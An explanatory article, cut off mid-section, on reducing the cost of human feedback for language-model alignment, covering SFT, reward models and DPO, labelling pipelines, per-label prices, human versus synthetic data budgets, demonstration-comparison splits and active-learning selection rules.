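# Collecting human feedback for AI alignment at lower cost: selective labelling, reuse of labels and crowd-sourced fine-tuning

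## What human feedback is and where the labour goes

Human feedback consists of people's judgements about a language model's text, which developers use to train the model further towards what people want. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model holds a lot of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model at this stage. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

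Developers call this further training "post-training". Today it includes imitation of good answers, training on people's preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and no human judge is needed. Most other requests need one, because no program can check whether a story is engaging or a piece of advice is kind.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

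People give this feedback in two main forms, and one short prompt can illustrate both. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Reddit post by a twenty-year-old who has his first real date the next day. He and his date will cycle half an hour to the beach, and he wants tips on what to bring and do. The model has to summarise the post in fewer than 48 tokens.

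A demonstration is a response that a person wrote or approved for the model to imitate, such as the poster's own summary in this example. A preference label, or comparison, is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. One summary might mention a date, the beach and a girl the poster met a few days ago, while another might add that this is his first date ever, that they are cycling and that he is nervous. The labeller reads the post and both summaries and picks one.

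Picking the better of two answers is usually much easier than writing one, which is the main reason developers collect comparisons. But a comparison carries less information than a written answer. As Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative.

### From labels to a trained model

The usual order of training goes back to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first supplied demonstrations for a set of roughly 13,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained the model to reproduce them, with the same loss as the original text prediction:

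L(SFT) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the demonstration, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the preceding tokens. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if its probability is 0.5 and 0.11 if its probability is 0.9. Lowering the loss makes the model more likely to produce the whole demonstration.

The contractors next ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine per prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. Ranking already produced more labels from each reading, but 36 comparisons from one ranking are less informative than 36 separate ones because they overlap heavily. The model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were separate examples.

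These comparisons train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a labeller will pick A 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction. Training minimises −log of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. If the difference were 4, the reward model would predict A with 98% probability. A label confirming this would have a loss of only 0.02 and barely change the model, but somebody would still have to read both responses to produce it. Selective labelling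 aims to reduce this wasted work by choosing which items people label, instead of having them label every item or a random sample.

In the third stage, the model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The training objective subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the SFT model, because the reward model's scores are reliable only on text similar to its training data. The reward model and this stage together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this stage. Contractors preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Apart from evaluation, the human work therefore goes into the demonstrations and comparisons.

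Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution. If π₀ is the reference model, normally the SFT model, the ideal model π* satisfies

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The Z term is practically impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference r(A) − r(B). Putting that difference into Bradley-Terry, with the model in training, π, in place of π*, leaves a loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) that involves only the language model and its reference:

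L(DPO) = −log σ( β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)] )

A is the response the labeller chose and B the one the labeller rejected. The loss falls when training raises the probability of A, relative to its starting value, by more than it raises that of B. At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the implied prediction is 50%. With β at 0.1, the two log-ratios must differ by 10 for the prediction to reach the 73% of the earlier example. Training weights each pair in proportion to how wrongly the model currently orders it, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO saves computation and engineering but does not by itself save any labels, since it needs the same comparisons as a reward model would.

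### Whose responses people judge

Comparison data is on-policy when the responses being compared come from the model now in training, and off-policy when they come from another model or an earlier version. In practice people use "on-policy" a little loosely, for responses from the current family of models. Keeping the data on-policy takes repeated labour, because the model's responses change as it trains and people have to judge the new ones. In Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the AI company Anthropic retrained its models roughly weekly for about five weeks while workers compared the newest models' responses.

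Whether fresh responses are worth collecting depends on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared on-policy and off-policy data by training three models on each with DPO. They measured length-corrected win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a reference answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points from on-policy data and 3.1 from off-policy data. Zephyr, which had been through SFT only, gained 5.6 points from on-policy data and 12.7 from off-policy data. After that off-policy round, Zephyr gained more from on-policy data in the next round, 12.5 points compared with 3.0. The third model, the small Phi-2, got slightly worse when trained on its own responses.

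Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages, an early one in which a model gains most from varied responses and a later one in which it gains most from good responses, which it can by then write itself. If so, old labels are most useful early in training. But the evidence is about where responses come from, not about human judges, because the ranking model PairRM made every label in the experiment.

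### One labelling job, from prompt to stored label

NVIDIA, the chip maker, has published an unusually full account of such a job. To build the *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the team drew prompts from two collections of real conversations and balanced them by features such as language, topic and complexity. Two different models from a pool of 17 then answered each prompt. Nearly all of this work was automated, apart from some manual screening for unsafe content.

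Substantial human work begins with writing the instructions, which must define "better" and settle the odd cases. NVIDIA's guidelines list eleven grounds for skipping a task, from personal data to requests for medical advice. Somebody also has to find people able to apply the instructions. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied NVIDIA with over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming questions. Lambert describes a typical vendor contract as six weeks of weekly batches, with more of the early batches discarded while both sides work out what they want.

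Annotators then read each item, which probably takes most of the hours. The average item has 2,638 characters of conversation and two responses of 1,695 characters each, about 6,000 characters in total, or roughly a thousand words of English. The guidelines also encourage annotators to search the web to check claims, but forbid AI tools. Three to five people do this independently for every item, so a single stored label can require several thousand words of reading.

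The choice itself is quick. Annotators rate the pair on a six-point scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no option for a tie, or mark that neither response is valid. They also write a justification of 10 to 50 words.

Combining the annotators' answers is mostly arithmetic. NVIDIA's procedure discards any item that at least one annotator marked invalid, keeps the three scores closest to one another, discards the item if those three still differ by more than 2, and rounds their average. For example, if four annotators answer −2, −2, −1 and 2, the procedure drops the 2, averages the rest to −1.67, and stores the label −2, which means response 1 is better. Items whose average rounds to zero stay in the public dataset as ties, but NVIDIA left ties out of reward-model training.

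People also do some of the checking. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier dataset in the series, for which every annotation went through at least two human reviews. The vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations.

### The datasets behind most experiments

Few researchers can afford to run such a job for every idea they want to test, so most experiments on saving labels draw on a handful of public datasets. These datasets differ in how their labellers were managed. For the Reddit comparisons, OpenAI trained its labellers, paid them by the hour and discussed hard cases with them, but usually collected only one label per comparison. Anthropic supervised its workers less closely for its HH-RLHF data (HH stands for helpful and harmless). Workers wrote their own messages to the model and chose the more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful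 one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic spot-checked their writing but not their choices. A small group produced most of the data, with roughly 20 workers accounting for about 80% of it at one point.

NVIDIA's original *HelpSteer* dataset (2023) had one annotator per response, while HelpSteer2 had at least three. NVIDIA trained reward models on different datasets from the same Llama 3 70B base. The one trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on the RewardBench test, and the one trained on HH-RLHF, which is more than ten times larger, scored 73.9%. Careful checking may explain part of that gap, but HelpSteer2 also contains responses from stronger models and rates five separate qualities instead of recording only a choice between responses.

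*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, contains no human labels. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A reward model trained only on these scores agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another a little under three-quarters of the time.

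| Dataset | Size | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR comparisons | 64,832 comparisons | Labellers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge, with training from OpenAI |
| HH-RLHF | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons | Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork |
| HelpSteer | About 37,000 rated responses | About 200 US annotators, through Scale AI |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts, two rated responses each | About 1,000 US annotators, through Scale AI |
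| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 comparisons | Over 6,400 annotators, through Scale AI and Translated |
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts, four rated responses each | GPT-4 |

Much of the research on label efficiency relies on what is in that last row, or something like it. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) uses 19,579 items from UltraFeedback. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which compares ways of picking response pairs to label, uses a large language model as the judge so that the experiments can be large and repeatable. Such a judge is a simulated annotator, meaning a model or a store of old labels that supplies answers in place of people. Models make their own mistakes in this role. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses. A method that halves the number of labels needed from a simulated annotator may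 not halve the number needed from a human team.

Human preference data is still hard to get. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and the largest recent public sets are in the HelpSteer series. In 2023, Meta reported using over a million comparisons for Llama 2, about 25 times as many as HelpSteer3-Preference contains. Collection can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a move towards automated judges, partly to cut that cost.

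A team can reduce the time people spend on feedback without removing them from the process. Before labelling starts, it can divide its budget more carefully between demonstrations and comparisons, and between labelling more items and collecting more opinions on each. It can show people only the comparisons likely to change the model, and retrain as labels arrive so that it can use each batch to choose the next. A model can label the easy cases while people label the hard ones. The team can also reuse labels and demonstrations from earlier projects, although the off-policy problem limits how useful they are for training a new model. Fine-tuning data can come from an open crowd instead of hired contractors, but some of the effort saved then goes into checking the crowd's work.

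## What a label costs and how to divide the budget

Published prices for a preference label range from about a tenth of a cent to more than a dollar. Most of the difference depends on whether a model or a person provides the label, but some of it arises because researchers use "preference label" for different jobs.

### Where the prices come from

Later papers reuse an estimate from Google. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained models on comparisons judged by a language model and calculated the savings. They took the human price from the list price of Google Cloud's annotation service, which averaged about $0.11 per 50 words. A Reddit post with two candidate summaries came to 304 words, so a human label cost 304 ÷ 50 × $0.11, or $0.67. They based the model's price on GPT-4, which then cost $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens. Each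 judgement took 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens, and they ran it twice, swapping the order of the summaries, because models tend to favour one position. A label from the model therefore cost just under $0.06.

Nobody paid either price, because the human labels were OpenAI's existing ones and the model-made labels came from Google's own PaLM 2. The calculation still shows how much a label's price depends on the amount of reading. At Google's rate, labelling one of HelpSteer3's general-purpose items, which average about 800 words, would cost about $1.76 per annotator, or $5.28 to $8.80 with three to five annotators.

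*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that at the Chinese technology company Tencent, having three people judge one pair cost ¥6.3 (nearly $0.90). GPT-3.5 judged all 36 pairs among nine responses to a prompt for ¥0.32, which is about 700 times cheaper per pair. However, its labels agreed with human checks only 58.6% of the time overall, and 48.1% of the time on multiple-choice questions, which is no better than chance. When the model first checked final answers against known ones, overall agreement rose to 68.4%, while the cost per prompt rose only to ¥0.35.

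*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of what human and synthetic data achieve for their cost. It puts the cost of a human pair at $1.30. A synthetic pair, for which models write the prompt, both responses and the label, costs $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation.

The $1.30 comes from another project. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 US crowdworkers try to make Anthropic's models say harmful things, and report that the workers cost at least $60,000. That is about $1.30 per conversation for the 45,000 conversations in the public release, or $1.55 for the 39,000 in the paper. A conversation usually had one to four turns. The worker wrote the messages and picked the more harmful of two replies after every turn, so in a four-turn conversation each comparison cost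 about 33 cents, including the writing.

Banerjee and colleagues could calculate the synthetic price more exactly, from token counts and a hosting company's rates. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, and judging them cost $1,052.67 because the judge voted 32 times on every pair. The total comes to $0.0102 for each of the 105,128 usable pairs. With a single vote, a pair would cost about a twentieth of that. It is unclear how much the extra votes helped. When Lee and colleagues averaged sixteen sampled explanations per label instead of using one, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, though their judge was a different model.

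Demonstrations have published prices too. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports that GPT-4o wrote maths solutions for $0.0023 each and judged responses for $0.0011 each. For human demonstrations, it cites $0.50 to $1.00 per example from a 2021 paper about benchmarks. That is close to Google's price for a comparison, even though writing an answer is much more work than choosing one, so the figure is probably too low for a long, careful answer.

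Model judges can also be expensive. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates the cost of using Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, to judge responses during reinforcement learning. At $35 per thousand searches, with 32,768 responses per step, the searches alone would cost $344,064 over 300 steps. The paper's method, which takes its reward from a model's internal features, would cost about $3,800.

| Source | What the price covers | Human | Model |
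|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | One comparison of Reddit summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Li and colleagues | One comparison; three people in the human case | ¥6.3 | About ¥0.009 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | One pair, including the prompt | $1.30 | $0.0102 or $0.0194 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | One demonstration | $0.50–1.00 | $0.0023 |
| *Features as Rewards* | One judgement with web search | – | $0.035 |

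### Costs outside the price per label

Most of these prices cover only annotators' pay or a model's running costs. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that including engineering and computing would raise their $60,000 figure at least tenfold. Lee and colleagues leave out the cost of training annotators and of setting up the model that replaces them. Lambert puts a small vendor contract at around $500,000 and thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model. Some of that waste occurs because vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead. A team whose training system is not ready may then have to keep buying comparisons of responses from a model it has little confidence in.

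Wages also vary a lot by place. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that its crowdworkers earned an estimated average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about twice the local average or more. Anthropic's workers on Mechanical Turk could earn $15 or more an hour, and those on Upwork earned at least $20.

Specialists cost more than any of these workers, but it is hard to say how much more because developers of leading models usually do not disclose what they pay for annotation. Lambert writes that, besides preference labels, human work now goes mainly into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. Buyers must book annotators for mathematics and programming weeks in advance. If a specialist earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on a comparison, the label costs $10, plus the vendor's share and the cost of any second opinion.

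### The same money spent on human or synthetic pairs

Banerjee and colleagues trained three open base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) separately for helpfulness and summarisation. They used budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 for each kind of data. Since $1,000 buys only 769 human pairs, they added a human budget of $13,000, which buys 10,000.

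An 8-billion-parameter SFT model generated the synthetic data. For helpfulness, it generated a conversation of one to three turns using a random persona, with two versions of the last reply. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, labelled the pair by majority vote. Filtering for length, repetition and stray commentary removed about half of the candidates. The human pairs came from existing datasets, with HelpSteer3 as the main source for helpfulness and OpenAI's Reddit comparisons for summarisation.

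Every run used each pair twice, first to train the model to imitate the chosen response and then, with DPO, to train it to prefer that response to the rejected one. A separate model, gpt-oss-20b, judged the responses to 2,048 test prompts by comparing each with a reference answer from the test set. Banerjee and colleagues ran every configuration twice with different random samples, and the curves had the same shape both times.

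Most of the helpfulness gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, the win rate levelled off for Llama and Qwen, while Olmo's fell from 0.876 to 0.794 at $1,000. Spending the same amounts on human-labelled HelpSteer3 pairs barely changed the win rates of all three models. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

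Synthetic data had a larger advantage in summarisation. Most of the gain came within the first $100, and human data did not match synthetic data at any budget. For Llama, the best synthetic win rate was 0.72 and the best human one 0.59. Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse. Its win rate fell from 0.41 to 0.20 with 230 pairs, and rose above its starting point again only at around 6,000 pairs, or $7,800. With 12,000 pairs it reached 0.53. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset disturbs a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it.

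Gains from synthetic data levelled off, probably because one small model wrote all of it and one judge labelled it, so later pairs added less and less that was new. Overtrained models also began to stop in the middle of their last sentence. As Olmo's win rate fell at $1,000, the share of its responses that broke off like this rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. A team can count such endings at each stage of training without paying for a judge. If the count jumps, the team can run a full evaluation, but a steady count does not prove that further training is safe.

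**Mixed budgets.** Banerjee and colleagues also divided $13,000 between the two kinds of data, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human pairs. Even then the synthetic pairs outnumbered the human ones, because a human helpfulness pair costs about 130 times as much:

human pairs / synthetic pairs = [α / (1 − α)] × (1 / 130)

Here α is the share of money that goes to human data. At 95%, the budget buys 9,500 human and about 64,000 synthetic pairs. At 99%, it buys 9,900 human and about 12,700 synthetic pairs. No mixture had a higher average win rate than the better pure source for the same model and task, and some did worse than both. Llama's mixed summarisation runs scored 0.52 to 0.56. Lee and colleagues had a similar result with model-made labels on real Reddit posts. Adding these labels to human ones gave a 71% win rate over the SFT model, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference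 small enough to be chance. Both experiments pooled the data and did not test whether people add more when they label only the cases that are hard for a model.

Training on one source of human data, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), made all three models worse than their untrained baselines. SHP infers preferences from Reddit votes instead of asking people to compare two responses. A comment counts as better than an earlier one on the same post if it has a higher score. But people also vote for jokes, and comments that more people see collect more votes. Forum comments also don't read like an assistant's replies. Banerjee and colleagues tried keeping only four question-and-answer forums, only pairs in which one score was more than double the other, and only one pair per post. This filtering did not close the gap. Lee and colleagues had also found no meaningful improvement from SHP, so the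 problem is probably not specific to one training setup.

### How well the comparison holds up

The comparison does not depend much on the borrowed price. Banerjee and colleagues redrew their curves for human prices between $1.00 and $1.60, and the pattern stayed the same. That range is narrow, but a wider one gives a similar answer. At 33 cents per human pair, 10,000 pairs would still cost $3,300. The price would have to fall to 4 cents for 10,000 pairs to cost $400, the budget at which synthetic data is already close to its best. With specialists at $10 per label, the same 10,000 would cost $100,000.

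A bigger concern is that the small human budgets allowed very little training. Every run went through its data twice in batches of 16, so the model got about ten updates per stage from the 76 pairs that $100 buys and 96 from 769 pairs, compared with over 12,000 in the $1,000 synthetic run. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that human datasets of this size are too small to train on meaningfully. A team with 769 good pairs could go through them more often or adjust the training settings, and might get better results than these. Banerjee and colleagues also used the same prompts in both stages of training, for human and synthetic data alike. Raghavendra and colleagues avoided this because it had hurt performance in their early experiments.

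Starting from base models probably also favours synthetic data, because they have not yet learned how an assistant replies and an 8-billion-parameter assistant can teach them this cheaply. The price of $0.0102 excludes any demonstrations used to train that assistant. A model that already behaves well might gain much less from synthetic data. A stronger generator could also raise the limit on what synthetic data can achieve, which Banerjee and colleagues leave open.

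Language models chose the preferred responses in the synthetic data and also scored the final models, and model judges have known biases that could favour one side. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66% of the time. With only 50 comparisons per task, each figure has a margin of error of about 12 or 13 points. Overall agreement also doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes favour the models trained on synthetic data.

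Two details of the setup might have biased the results towards the synthetic data. First, the test prompts for helpfulness came from HH-RLHF, and the researchers had modelled their synthetic conversations on HH-RLHF and matched its conversation lengths. HelpSteer3 items are nearly six times as long on average. Second, the judge for summarisation was told to put format and brevity first, so a summary with repeated passages or exposed reasoning should lose to a tidier one even if the tidier one covers less. The synthetic data had been filtered to remove such faults, and models trained on it wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on the human data. Tidiness may therefore explain some of the gap in summarisation. On helpfulness, where the judge was not told to favour brevity, the synthetic-trained models won despite writing much shorter answers, so a bias towards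 long answers cannot explain their lead.

### Demonstrations or comparisons

A team also has to divide its money between demonstrations and comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues tested how to do this with more than a thousand training runs on four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions, and school mathematics. For each budget, from 100 to 20,000 examples, they gave 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples to SFT and the rest to DPO, at first assuming that both kinds of example cost the same.

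With fewer than about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. As the budget grew, the best share of comparisons rose. The split could matter more than the size of the budget. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

Training without any demonstrations was a mistake, most clearly in mathematics. In one test question, two pairs of heels together cost $5 less than a pair of boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base model replied "$200" with no working. After training on 10,000 comparisons and no demonstrations, it wrote numbered steps but got stuck repeating the same line. With 1,000 demonstrations alone, it set out its working properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. With 1,000 demonstrations followed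 by 9,000 comparisons, it answered correctly.

Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. DPO keeps the model close to its reference, and a base model that tends to answer in a few words is a poor reference for step-by-step reasoning. Training on a few demonstrations first shifts the reference to the right style. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations improved results on mathematics by 15 to 20%. The benefit came more gradually in tasks that depend more on style.

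They then varied the price of a demonstration from ten times that of a comparison to a fifth of it. At most of these prices, spending mainly on comparisons after some initial SFT still worked best. It was better to spend more on demonstrations only if the budget was small or if they were much cheaper than comparisons. The helpfulness demonstrations were the responses that HelpSteer annotators had rated highest, and GPT-4o wrote the mathematics ones, so the experiments did not involve people writing expert answers.

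Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, ask how precisely a team needs to get the split right. They define a near-optimal region, which contains every split whose result comes close enough to the best one:

R(ε) = { r : P(r) ≥ (1 − ε) × P(best) }

Here r is the share of the budget for demonstrations, P(r) is the final model's score, and ε is the loss a team will tolerate. If the best split gives 60% accuracy in mathematics and the tolerance is 10%, the region includes every split that reaches at least 54%. At this tolerance, the region covered 55% to 75% of possible splits on most tasks for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It was wider when demonstrations cost more than comparisons.

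This is reassuring, with some limits. The results are for budgets of at least 5,000 examples, because smaller ones gave erratic curves. They also come mostly from the same five splits that Raghavendra and colleagues used, although a check with nine gave similar results. More importantly, the tolerance applies to the whole score, not to the improvement. Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 on helpfulness before training and about 2.3 after it. With a 10% tolerance, any score above 2.07 counts as near-optimal, so a split could lose three-quarters of the improvement and still qualify. The near-optimal region can also be very narrow. When Wang and colleagues measured the budget in computing time, where the DPO stage takes about twice as long as SFT, the region in mathematics shrank to a single split for the 1-billion-parameter model and a quarter of the range for the 8-billion one.

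To find a good split for a large model, Wang and colleagues suggest the following procedure:

1. Train the smallest model of the same family on all five splits at the full budget.
2. Choose a tolerance of 5% to 10% and find the splits that fall within it.
3. Use the midpoint of that range for the large model.

In their tests, the split found by the small-model search was near-optimal for the larger model in 94.3% of cases at a 5% tolerance and 97.1% at 10%. Dividing the budget in half was much less reliable at the 5% tolerance. For Llama on helpfulness, it succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 95% for the small-model search.

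The search costs about $2 in computing for a 1-billion-parameter model and 10,000 examples, but it requires more data than the team plans to buy. Testing every split from 0% to 100% at a budget of 10,000 takes 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, which together are twice the budget. Wang and colleagues used existing datasets. A team with no data yet would have to run the search on public or synthetic data for a similar task and hope that the best split is also right for its own.

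### Spending $1,000 and $13,000

| | $1,000 buys | $13,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs at $1.30 | 769 | 10,000 |
| Human labels at $0.67, responses already available | About 1,490 | About 19,400 |
| Synthetic helpfulness pairs at $0.0102 | About 98,000 | About 1.27 million |
| Synthetic summarisation pairs at $0.0194 | About 51,500 | About 670,000 |

With $1,000 and a base model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, it is better to buy synthetic data, and to spend only $200 to $400 on it. Buying all 98,000 helpfulness pairs brought little or no further gain, and made Olmo worse. The rest of the money would be better spent on evaluation. At $1.30 each, $600 pays for about 460 human comparisons between the new model and the old one, enough to measure a win rate to within 5 percentage points. The study used only 50 human comparisons per task.

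Teams that need human judgement in the training data, for instance because no model judge is reliable in their subject, should start with demonstrations if they have $1,000 to spend. At $1.00 each, that buys 1,000 demonstrations, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that demonstrations alone worked best up to about that number.

At $13,000, whether human data is worth buying depends on the task. For summarisation, synthetic data still did better at a small fraction of the price. For helpfulness, 10,000 human pairs beat the best synthetic result on two of three models, so human data is a reasonable purchase if the last few points of performance matter and the data is carefully collected, as in HelpSteer3.

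A team with $13,000 that buys demonstrations and comparisons separately could begin by spending a quarter of it on demonstrations. At $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, that gives 3,250 demonstrations and about 14,500 comparisons. This share of demonstrations is well above the small share that solved the cold-start problem in mathematics. But if the work needs specialists at $10 per label, the same budget buys only 1,300 labels, which is close to the dataset size at which demonstrations should come first.

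## Choosing which comparisons people should label

Selective labelling needs a way to pick the useful comparisons before anybody reads them. Most papers that propose a selection formula report a gain over random choice, but a broad 2026 test of one popular formula found no consistent gain.

### The selection loop

Selective labelling normally runs as a loop, which machine-learning researchers call active learning. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, set out an early version for DPO:

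1. Sample a few thousand prompts from a pool.
2. Generate two responses to each prompt with the current model.
3. Score every pair with an acquisition rule, a formula that ranks unlabelled items by how useful a label on each would be.
4. Send the 128 highest-scoring pairs for labelling.
5. Retrain the model on all the labels collected so far.
6. Repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

In the experiment on Reddit summaries, each round started with 2,048 pairs, and the labeller saw only 128 of them. The other 94% or so used computing time, but nobody had to read them. A budget of 512 labels allowed four rounds, and the model wrote new responses in each one, which kept the data on-policy.

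### Selecting before or after labelling

Selecting comparisons saves labour only if it happens before people read them. A team that pays for labels on 60,000 comparisons and trains on the best 20,000 may get a better model, but it still pays for all 60,000.

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* describes a method that could be used before labelling, because it needs no human labels. GPT-4o writes a reference answer to each prompt, and the method scores each candidate response by its similarity to that answer. For each prompt, it calculates the average and variance of the scores. It sets aside the third of prompts with the highest variance, then keeps the half of the remainder with the higher averages. The selected 33% of the data consists of prompts whose responses are all fairly good and fairly close in quality. Scoring costs about $0.005 per item, so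 scoring three items to choose one adds about $0.015 to the $0.67 cost of a human label.

The experiments reused stored labels, so they didn't save any labelling. Most used UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels. Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO on the selected third, reached a win rate of 17.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 13.5% for a random third and 18.2% for the full dataset. Selection helped much more with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, where the win rate was 25.2% for the selected third and 4.9% for a random third. But Mistral-7B trained with DPO did no better with selected data than with random data. On the one dataset with human labels, the results differed too little to mean much, at 5.0% for the selected third, 4.5% for a random third and 4.7% for the full dataset.

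Disagreements between the same scores and the stored labels can also reveal probable labelling mistakes. Finding these mistakes improves a dataset but doesn't reduce the labelling work, which people have already done.

### Entropy and reward margin

Two simple acquisition rules use only the language model in training. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers:

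H(x) ≈ −(1/N) Σₙ log π(yₙ | x)

Here y₁ to y_N are responses sampled from the model, eight of them in Muldrew and colleagues' experiments. The entropy is 0.69 if each sampled response has a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if each has a probability of 0.01. High entropy can mean that the model does not know the answer, but a request for a poem also has high entropy because it has many good answers. Prompts that need long answers also tend to score higher, because the formula adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Entropy also does not indicate which answer people would prefer.

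The reward margin comes closer to that. It uses the reward implied by DPO, without the term that cancels:

margin = |r̂(x,A) − r̂(x,B)|, where r̂(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

Muldrew and colleagues select the pairs with the largest margins, where the model is most confident, hoping to catch cases in which it is wrong. DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model orders it. If the margin is 2, the model gives its favoured response an 88% chance of winning, so the weight is 0.12 if the label confirms the prediction and 0.88 if it contradicts it. A pair with a margin of zero has a weight of 0.5 either way. By this measure alone, large-margin pairs are better to label than zero-margin pairs only if the model gets more than half of them wrong.

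Choosing pairs with large margins might also help by avoiding pairs of nearly identical responses, which have margins close to zero. DPO multiplies the weight by the difference between the two responses' gradients. A response's gradient is the direction in which training would change the model's parameters to make that response more likely. Nearly identical responses have nearly identical gradients, so a label on them changes the model very little.

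In the first round, the model is still identical to its reference, so every margin is zero and choosing comparisons by margin is effectively random.

Some later papers describe the rule in reverse. *CoAct* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, says it selects the least certain pairs, and *Alignment Data Map* also cites it as favouring small margins. Results reported for a "margin rule" in different papers may therefore come from opposite rules.

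### Noise and lack of knowledge

A reward model can predict 50% for a comparison because people would split evenly on it, or because the model has not yet learned what they prefer. One model's prediction does not distinguish these cases, but comparing predictions from several reward models can.

Suppose four reward models each estimate the probability that people will prefer response A. For one pair of summaries they give 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. For another they give 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the variances differ:

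variance = (1/4) Σᵢ (pᵢ − 0.5)²

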